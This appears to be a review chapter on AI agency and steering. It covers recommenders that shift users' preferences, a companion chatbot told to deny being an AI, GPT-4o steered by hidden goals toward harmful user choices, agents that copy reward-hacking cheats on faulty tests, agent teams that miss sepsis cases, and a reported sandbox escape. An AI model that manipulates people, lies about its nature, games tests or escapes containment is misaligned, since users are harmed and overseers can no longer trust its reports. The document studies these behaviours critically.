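The recommender trained for long-term engagement got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their original preferences, users got about zero value from what they ended up choosing. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat, and it worked nearly as well when training used the estimated model of users instead of the true one. However, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and random recommendations are a questionable standard for how a person's tastes should develop.

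Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found a deeper difficulty with choosing a standard. In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. The sum is positive from the third onwards, so a recommender that scores each one by Bob's preferences at the time and maximises the total will convert him. Using his starting preferences avoids this, but if he already believes in conspiracies, the recommender will keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action. Optimising only for the near future helped in some cases and created new incentives for influence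 in others.

A system that does what people intend may still fail to protect them if it also shapes their intentions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system can do this without trying to gain power. In their simulations, recommendations changed people's values drastically even when they were ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. That result depends on how the simulated values respond to repeated pressure, and the field experiments have not measured people's responses over such long periods.

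These papers establish that training *can* reward a recommender for changing its users. They don't establish how often it does so on real platforms.

### Whether recommenders in use steer people

A recommender that ranks posts by predicted clicks steers in a narrow sense. It puts a post at the top because the user will probably click on it, and if people stopped clicking, retraining would move the post down. The more worrying claim is that the recommender chooses posts for their effect on what users will want later. To test this with the causal criterion, a researcher would have to change a post's effect on users' later tastes without changing today's clicks, then see whether the recommender still showed it. Piccardi, Gauthier, Stray and their colleagues instead changed the feed and measured how users responded. Luo and colleagues observed a recommender responding to its users, but it could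 have been responding only to what they had just watched.

Some companies have trained recommenders to take later effects into account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a YouTube system in which one change raised viewing time by 0.85%. The designers assumed that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow, but the survey notes that they never isolated this effect as the cause of the gain. Viewing time might have risen because the system offered a better selection of videos.

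There is also some evidence that platforms are not very good at steering people. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had been the best possible at keeping people on the site, a ranking designed for another purpose should not have done better. However, the experiment covered only desktop computers, and X may have been trying to maximize something other than time on the site.

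The case that recommender systems steer their users is stronger if we count the company as part of the system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. They also compare users who got the new features with a group that did not, over six to twelve months, on measures such as the number of daily users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day comparison of this kind at Netflix with 8.56 million subscribers. When a company keeps the versions that bring people back, it does by hand what population-based training did automatically. The company and its recommender together then steer people towards returning, even if each model only predicts the next click.

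This kind of selection could favour versions that narrow people's tastes or strengthen their habits, but it could also favour versions that people have good reason to prefer. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. The number of people who return does not show whether they are satisfied or their wants have changed.

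A company could weaken the incentive to change users by using only short tests to choose between versions of its recommender, but it would then miss slow harm. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years, so Facebook would have left the controls off if it had looked only at the first month.

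## A month of conversations with a companion chatbot

People see a companion chatbot as an agent much more readily than a recommender, because it writes to them itself and can remember what they said last week, while a recommender influences them by sorting what others have written. Yun and colleagues built Day, the chatbot that suggested the trip to the bookstore, to find out who controls such conversations. They concluded that the person and the chatbot construct agency together, turn by turn, and that neither has it alone. If that held for every chatbot, designers could not build one without agency.

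The researchers recruited 22 adults by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Their average age was 24, and many were students or worked in technology. The study required only eight five-minute chats, but participants talked with Day for an average of 3.4 hours over about 26 days in the summer of 2025. They knew from the consent form that Day was an AI chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but not that it had goals for each conversation.

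### How Day worked

Day consisted of two language models. At the start of each chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 30 to 40 seconds processing all the participant's earlier conversations and wrote a plan. The plan contained a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, memories to bring up and a few goals. One participant drank coffee every day although she disliked it, and Day's goals for her included exploring what this ritual meant to her emotionally. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote the replies, with the plan included in its instructions for every message.

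Gemini planned according to one of two strategies. Under the *vertical* strategy, Day stayed on a few subjects and kept asking about them even when the participant tried to move on. Under the *horizontal* strategy, it switched between subjects to find out new things. Day used the vertical strategy until 22 July, the horizontal strategy for the next month, and the vertical strategy again after that, so 18 of the 22 participants unknowingly talked to both versions.

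The researchers also gave Day a personality. They instructed it never to identify itself as an AI, to behave as though it had a body that could eat, sleep and feel pain, and to say so when it was bored. They also told it to press for more if somebody answered a question with a single word.

### What participants said before and after the reveal

After the month of chatting, each participant had an interview of about 40 minutes, which Yun and colleagues call a *progressive transparency interview*. For the first 20 minutes, participants reread their own chats and picked out moments that struck them. They then spent ten minutes reading anonymous extracts from other people's chats, and some began to notice that Day used similar patterns with everyone. The researchers waited until the last stage to show them the profile, advice, memories and goals behind Day's replies, and asked how this changed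 their view of the earlier conversations.

Eleven of the 22 said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. Twelve followed its suggestions. Besides the couple who went to the bookstore, some participants meditated for about five minutes and then came back to tell Day how it went. Others resisted, including one woman who answered Day's questions with her own so that it would work for her instead of the other way round.

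All 22 participants reinterpreted their conversations after the reveal. One decided that Day had been the "mastermind" of their conversations, while another said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. A participant who believed that Day had learned to avoid deep subjects found out that the horizontal version avoided them with everybody. Eleven participants became more critical of this kind of apparent learning, but 16 still gave Day credit for adapting to them. Participants also kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

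Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that people still perceive agency after they understand the mechanism. But the reveal had just shown participants a list of Day's goals. Someone who reads that a chatbot has instructions to explore subjects in depth, and then says that it wanted depth, is summarizing the instructions fairly. To test whether knowing how a chatbot works removes the impression of agency, researchers would have to show people that it had no goals and see whether they still talked as if it did.

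An old anecdote comes closer to such a test. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells it from Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to what people typed. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. She apparently responded to ELIZA as a social partner, although it had no plan for her and she knew how it had come about.

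### Three loci and four dimensions

Yun and colleagues analysed the interviews with a grid of 12 cells. Three *loci* describe where agency lies: in the human, in the AI, or in both together (hybrid agency). Four *dimensions* describe what form it takes. Intention is forming a goal or taking a stance, and execution is acting on it with some effect. Adaptation is adjusting to feedback, and delimitation is setting limits on what can happen in the conversation. A single remark may belong in several cells.

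In one chat, Day mentioned that it had just eaten leftover pizza and asked a participant why she felt guilty about a lazy afternoon. She asked how an AI could eat pizza. Day replied that it wasn't an AI and jokingly asked whether the lazy day had confused her. Day's question about guilt sets a topic, so it belongs under AI intention. Her question about the pizza tests what Day will admit, which is human intention. Day's denial closes off a subject, so it fits AI delimitation. If she then changed how she talked to Day, that would be human adaptation, and the exchange as a whole would count as hybrid. (She doesn't seem to have believed the denial, since in her last messages she asked whether Day ever went offline when a user was inactive.)

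The grid helps separate things that people tend to confuse when they say a chatbot "took over", but it doesn't distinguish steering from following a rule. Day's denial followed directly from the instruction never to identify itself as an AI, and it would probably have given much the same answer however the participant was going to react.

### Whether the participants and Day built agency together

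The researchers' conclusion that agency is jointly constructed follows partly from how they set up the analysis. They define hybrid agency by stating that agency is fundamentally relational and co-constructed, and their coding rules apply this definition. If a participant only repeated what Day had suggested, the researchers coded AI agency. If the participant did something in response, such as going to a shop or ending the chat, they added the codes for human execution and hybrid agency.

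This rule counts the bookstore visit as hybrid agency, but it would also count a visit the couple made because of a poster in the shop window. The rule assumes step 3 of the argument from interaction, that to affect another is to exercise agency, so the results cannot support that step. The interviews do show influence in both directions. For example, one participant started using exclamation marks because Day used them, and Day switched languages when participants did.

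Whether Day also steered people is a separate question, and the answer may differ between effects. Its goals included getting people to reveal more of themselves, and it pressed for more when they gave short answers. That looks like steering, but a fixed habit of asking again would look the same. The researchers could have told the two apart by adding a note to Day's plan that a certain participant opened up only when left alone. A system steering towards disclosure would then have stopped pressing that participant. The bookstore suggestion is a weaker case, because the published instructions and sample goals are about getting to know people and don't mention getting them out of the house. It may just have been typical of what a friendly character would write.

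The study cannot show what happens when a designer removes agency, because every participant talked to a Day that had goals, remembered earlier chats and claimed to have a body. The switch between strategies suggests that instructions affect which kind of agency people perceive, since participants found the vertical version pushy and the horizontal one spontaneous. However, which version participants got depended on the date, and people who met the second version already knew Day better. The 22 participants were also mostly young and educated, and many were deliberately testing the system, so their reactions are a poor guide to how the public would react. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that without data from other systems they cannot separate general features of such conversations from peculiarities of Day.

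Five participants objected when Day described physical actions, such as making coffee, and one said that its claim to have eaten lunch made the conversation less immersive. The researchers could have removed those claims by deleting a few lines from the prompt.

### How it felt as a kind of evidence

In a later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) defend this way of studying AI, arguing that researchers should ask "How did it feel?" as well as how well a system performed. Phenomenology is the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, proposed setting aside assumptions about what a thing really is to examine how it appears to someone. The progressive transparency interview adapts this method. Participants first describe Day as it appeared to them, and the researchers then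 bring back the facts about it one layer at a time to see which parts of the experience change.

Such interviews can reveal why people acted as they did, which a chat log usually can't. One participant gave Day short answers because she was uneasy about talking to an AI, and another was sometimes just tired. In the log, both would look like a lack of interest. A third stopped teasing Day because he felt as if he was being mean to someone. One person felt dragged along by Day, while another, who was thinking about how the software worked, always felt in control. Behavioural tests of deception record what a model does, so they would miss these reasons and feelings.

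Yun and colleagues go further and treat feelings such as guilt and unease as evidence that something genuinely relational happened between participants and Day. The feelings were real and changed what people did, but they are evidence only about the participants. Readers grieve for characters in novels, and their grief doesn't show that the characters took part in anything. Guilt towards Day is good evidence that participants attributed agency to it, but little evidence of whether Day was steering the conversations.

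These methods also leave a lot to interpretation. Yun and colleagues describe a participant who became friendly with Day in Italian before it forgot their earlier chats and changed gender. They call this a profound breakdown and say she felt she had lost her "bestie". In a reconstructed diary from the original study, which seems to cover the same episode, she is "not sad but deeply annoyed" and wonders why she has to repeat everything. The researchers assembled the diary from her chats and interview, partly with Claude's help, so it isn't clear which description is closer to what she felt. They say their methods provide depth instead of breadth and need quantitative studies alongside them.

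First-person judgements can be part of a controlled test, though. In a companion study that used the same conversations, several AI personas answered dilemmas in the participant's voice. One persona drew on the participant's chats with Day, and another had deliberately inverted values. Participants rated the answers without knowing which persona had given them. On personalised questions, the chat-based persona matched them 77% of the time and the inverted one 25%. The interviews about agency had no comparable control, such as a blind comparison between versions of Day with and without goals.

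### Measuring the agency a chatbot expresses

In an earlier paper, *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure agency from the dialogue itself. They took four features of agency from the psychologist Albert Bandura and defined levels for how strongly a speaker expresses each. *Intentionality* is strong when a speaker states a preference, such as wanting a blue chair, and absent when she just accepts her partner's choice. *Motivation* means giving reasons for a preference. *Self-efficacy* means sticking to it after the other person argues against it, and *self-regulation* means adjusting it or offering a compromise.

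The researchers collected 83 conversations in which two interior designers chose a chair for a room. Afterwards, the designers reported who had influenced each part of the chair, such as its legs or colour. A designer had high agency over a part if she had influenced it alone, medium if both designers had, and low if only the other designer had. The researchers matched these reports to 454 extracts, each with a label for both designers. Designers with high agency expressed clear preferences more often than those with low agency.

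Language models were not very good at recognising agency from the text. The best one, a version of GPT-3 trained on these conversations, scored 57 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 34 for random guessing. Sharma and colleagues then tried to produce chatbots with more agency. When they only instructed GPT-3 to have preferences and defend them, its average agency was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding ten example dialogues that strongly expressed the four features raised this to 1.22. These scores come from the imperfect classifier, but 13 interior designers who compared chatbots also tended to find this version the most agentic.

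So a developer can increase or decrease the agency a chatbot expresses by changing its prompt. It is less clear that this changes whether the chatbot steers the conversation towards an outcome. A model that has seen examples of people insisting on wooden legs may insist on them too, even if insisting makes its partner less likely to agree. A model could steer without expressing any preference, by asking only questions that lead towards one answer.

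The scale used by Sharma and colleagues also makes one designer's high agency the other's low agency. If one designer decided on the legs, the other didn't, so the data contain 308 high labels and 308 low ones. In the Day study, Yun and colleagues found that control of a conversation was rarely zero-sum. The two results don't conflict, because the two groups use "agency" for different things. Sharma and colleagues measured influence over a particular decision, where it makes sense to ask whose influence was greater.

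### Comparisons with other versions of a chatbot

Larger experiments have since made some of the comparisons that the Day study lacked. In the first experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions not to pose as a human or claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end of a scale.

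The second figure probably overstates what people believed. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% its response speed, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A second experiment with 2,400 people varied the design. A chatbot with a human name, informal language, variable delays and a warm manner seemed more humanlike than a plain one, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but no more conscious or intelligent. Removing Day's pretence would probably reduce the agency people attribute to it but not eliminate it, because much of what people respond to is fluent, immediate answers.

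A four-minute chat cannot show what develops over a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the same model. They made its replies warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had life experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant.

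On a scale from tool to friend, people with the warm versions placed their chatbot 14.5 points closer to "friend" than people with the cold versions, although the average was still nearer to "tool". They were also 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Attachment was greatest with the moderately warm version, but there was still some with the coldest. When the study finished, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, including many who had the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues asked about friendship and consciousness, not agency itself, but their results suggest that design substantially affects how people regard a chatbot, within limits.

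The experiment also shows how training could favour warmth that doesn't benefit people. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, so they measure the appeal of warmth when it is strongest.

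None of these experiments varied the chatbot's goals. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did, by giving GPT-4o different instructions in an experiment with 233 people. Participants read about a problem, such as a conflict with a close friend, and rated four ways of dealing with it, one good and three harmful. They then discussed the problem with an assistant and rated the options again. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden goal of getting the user to choose a particular harmful option.

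In these emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking with the assistant that had the hidden goal, compared with 13% for the neutral one. Also giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference. Fewer than one in ten people who talked with either manipulative version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and most found it helpful. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious, but interviews are evidently an unreliable way to detect steering.

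The scenarios were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own friendships. Still, all the assistants used the same model, and leaving out the hidden goal prevented most of the harmful switches. Sabour and colleagues think that biases in the model may still have affected the choices of people who talked with the neutral assistant. The size of any such effect is unknown, because everyone in the experiment talked with an assistant, and some people might have changed their ratings just from thinking about the problem for longer.

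## AI agents that copy one another's cheating

AI agents now often work in teams that share files and messages, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. If agency arises between parties, as the relational view holds, such teams are a good place to look for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents in teams pick up *reward hacking* from each other. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program might notice that the test uses only one list and write a program that only prints the right answer for that list.

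### One accepted cheat

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to change the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

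Agents working in teams could open a file containing their teammates' code from the previous round. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheats in that experiment came from real teammates, so the agents that saw one may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. To rule this out, Vaid wrote the file himself in most of the other experiments, usually with code from a real cheater, and changed one feature at a time. With no cheat in the file, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, and with one accepted cheat it did so 96% of the time. GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Anthropic's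 Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions, not from being in a team.

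Vaid fixed the design and analysis of all 17 experiments in writing beforehand. The experiments included 20,111 agents from six leading models, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of that total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are much firmer for that model than for AI agents in general.

### Permission, imitation and steering

Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A cheat in the file also shows agents a method that works, which no honest program in these experiments could do. Both explanations have some support. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

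The sentence about acceptance resembles the causal test for steering, because it changes what agents know about the effects of passing. Their behaviour changed too, as it would if they were steering towards acceptance. But agents that were only steering towards acceptance should have mostly stopped copying cheats once they saw them rejected or penalised. Many continued, which looks more like imitating a worked example, although some may have expected to escape the audit.

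Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the original conversation. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the change in behavior came from the text they were working from.

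### Contagion in larger networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater. Agents saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

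The comparison between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted files, because neighbours also share other influences. In a separate experiment, for example, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though there was no cheat to copy. Outside the laboratory, agents may end up together because they were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents exchanging exploits through a message board, and suggests that few would have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

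Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a team chat, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. Despite the same warning, 82% copied a cheat that the file already showed as accepted.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also behave worse in a team without copying anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

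The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams achieved business goals better but were less aligned.

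Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the coders mostly worked only on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed sepsis cases, or to try to fix the problem after noticing it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but for only 16% of the recommender gap, which was not a significant share. Even the 84% figure doesn't establish that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them instead of assigning them. The language model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts also had access to how well each program had done.

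The tests of remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the remedies at random. Having agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety all failed to close the gap reliably. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could edit any part of it. On the sepsis task, averaged across models, this remedy raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, while using a single agent raised it by 24. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other developers' models.

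### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different user, with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The users' requests competed for a shared resource, which was a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a shared project. The teams got worse overall results in all four settings. With the computing budget, for example, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

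The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. In the group orders and bookings, the problem was often timing. The agent that completed the order was sent the user's special request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in the text it was working from in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders unchanged, 46% honoured the request, compared with 73% when they added a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

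At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to book patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Opus 5 teams also did better there when their agents couldn't message each other.

### What a test of a lone agent can miss

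GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when tested alone and 94% of the time in a team, an increase that the solo result gave little reason to expect. However, researchers can study an agent's behaviour in a team without assembling one. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single agent and a file that appeared to contain teammates' work. Such a test has to vary what the agent sees, including how much cheating there is and whether anyone has approved it.

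Models differ greatly in how often they copy a teammate's cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed agents ten programs by a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own programs, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its code using the error messages, it cheated in 25% of cases. A single score for a model's tendency to copy would hide the difference between GPT-5.5's two rates.

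Hu and colleagues also calculated when cheating will spread from such individual responses. Suppose each agent sees $k$ earlier programs that passed the tests, and a small fraction $x$ of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about $kx$. If an agent that sees one cheats with probability $\theta_1$, and agents that see none write a passing program with probability $u_0$, the fraction of cheats in the next round is about

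$$x_{\text{next}}\approx \mathcal{R}x,\qquad \mathcal{R}=\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

With five programs and a success rate of 0.5, an agent that copies a lone cheat 5% of the time gives $\mathcal{R}=0.5$, so cheating halves each round. If it copies 20% of the time, $\mathcal{R}=2$ and cheating doubles each round while it is still rare. A modest difference in how often individual agents copy a cheat can therefore determine whether cheating dies out or takes over.

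Researchers still need to run whole groups of agents, because they may not guess what the agents will show each other. Hu and colleagues found that in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments in cheating code gradually justified it more persuasively. A tester who had planted only the original code would have missed this. The late messages in the group orders are another example, since they depended on when several agents acted.

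### Whether the group is the agent

Miehling and colleagues go beyond the claim that groups need testing and argue that a system of simple agents can have a type of collective agency as a whole. They base this on the causal criterion, which makes the claim testable. A group would have this agency if it adapted to keep reaching an outcome that none of its members was pursuing. The idea has some plausibility because a market can respond to a shortage even though no trader is trying to end it.

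The three studies of cheating, teams and shared resources do not provide such evidence. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a planted file, so the effect doesn't require a group. The sepsis and computing-budget teams pursued their overall goals less effectively than one agent did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from collective steering. The safety lead remedy worked by giving one agent different instructions and more power, so it doesn't support the relational view either, even though responsibility depends on how agents relate to each other.

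A better case for the group comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of everyone else in its group and asked it to choose between two positions. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first position fitted the formula

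$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, and $h$ is the model's own bias. In an evenly divided group, an agent with $\beta=2$ and a slight bias towards the first opinion, $h=0.1$, chooses that opinion 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. If 90% of the others hold the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time, and the group stays with the second.

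Two groups of identical agents can therefore settle on opposite opinions because they started differently. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the new opinion, although no member remembered earlier rounds. The group has a kind of memory that one cannot find by examining a single member. But the formula for how one agent responds to the opinions it sees, together with the starting opinions, predicts what the group will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) similarly finds that interaction can create biases absent in individual models, but that large enough groups follow predictable paths.

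*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between two options, and a group did better if its members didn't all choose the same one. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition all nine members of a group had the same number, and in the other they had different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. GPT-5.6 Sol groups averaged 5.12 completed tasks with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. If an agent's number affects which option it tends to choose, mixing the numbers will spread out a group's choices. The average agent may behave the same in both conditions, so the difference has to be measured at the group level, but explaining it doesn't require a collective agent.

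A tendency to copy accepted cheats belongs to the model, although a defender of the relational view could reply that it is itself a relation to others. Fragility is also a tendency to respond to something else, such as being struck, but it belongs to the glass. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna responded differently to the same file because they are different models. Designers can change the model or change what its teammates' work looks like. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would let agents keep building on each other's work while making it harder for a cheat to gain approval.

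## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

An AI agent that cheats or misreads a rule can do less harm if a person has to approve its next step. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025) want to keep some human control of this kind over every agent. They don't object to agents in general, but they oppose systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such a system might override the people in charge of it.

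Mitchell and colleagues deliberately base their proposal on autonomy rather than agency. They argue that the more control people give up to a system, the more can go wrong. They doubt that AI agents have agency at all, because nobody has shown that AI systems have mental states such as beliefs and desires, and they see no philosophical value in agency that would offset the added risk.

### Five levels of control

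Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program a language model controls. In ordinary software, the developer decides which instructions run and in what order. The table illustrates their five levels with the example of a customer who tells an online shop that her $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

| Level | What the model controls | The refund request |
|---|---|---|
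| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | The model drafts a reply, and a clerk decides whether to pay. |
| Router | Which of the developer's procedures runs | The model labels the message "refund", which starts the shop's fixed refund procedure. |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model requests a $40 refund for this order, and the software pays it. |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | The model looks up the order, asks for a photo, checks the shop's policy, pays, and confirms that the payment arrived. |
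| Fully autonomous agent | The functions themselves | The customer paid by gift card and the shop has no function for refunding those, so the model writes and runs a new program. |

Mistakes become harder to catch at the higher levels. If a simple processor misreads the order number, the clerk may notice. A multi-step agent that misreads it may look up somebody else's order, find that the return period is over and refuse the refund, with each step following logically from the last. The new gift-card program might select the wrong records and refund hundreds of people. It has no built-in limit because nobody at the shop expected such a program.

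Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find three patterns of risk. *Inherent* risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. *Amplified* risks grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with access to more of a person's data can leak more of it. *Countervailing* risks grow with autonomy too, but so do the benefits. An agent that handles a whole task can save more time, but its errors may take longer to correct. The patterns can overlap. A language model can state a falsehood at any level, and the falsehood does more damage if the system also acts on it.

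The researchers drew on product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and did not count accidents, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a judgement. It is plausible if everything else stays the same, since each level of autonomy adds ways for things to go wrong. But a router that chooses between two emergency procedures in a hospital could do more harm than an agent that writes its own code to sort holiday photos.

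### Three meanings of full autonomy

In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues classify any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. Coding agents now do this routinely, so by that standard the proposal has already failed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but that can be true only under a stricter definition of full autonomy.

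The words "beyond predefined constraints" suggest limiting what an agent's code can reach. Developers often run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. The shop's payment company could also reject any refund above $50, whatever program requested it. Such limits work even on code that nobody foresaw. With them in place, the amount of control the shop gives up depends less on whether the agent writes code than on what the code can reach. Sandboxes can fail, as happened when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so these limits don't justify removing human oversight.

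In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently, as applying to AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. The agent that wrote the gift-card program would not qualify, because it was still pursuing the shop's goal. They place systems that adapt to changes while pursuing a set objective below this level, but they think autonomous weapons of this kind, without oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence. If so, the lack of oversight matters more than whether the system chooses its own goals.

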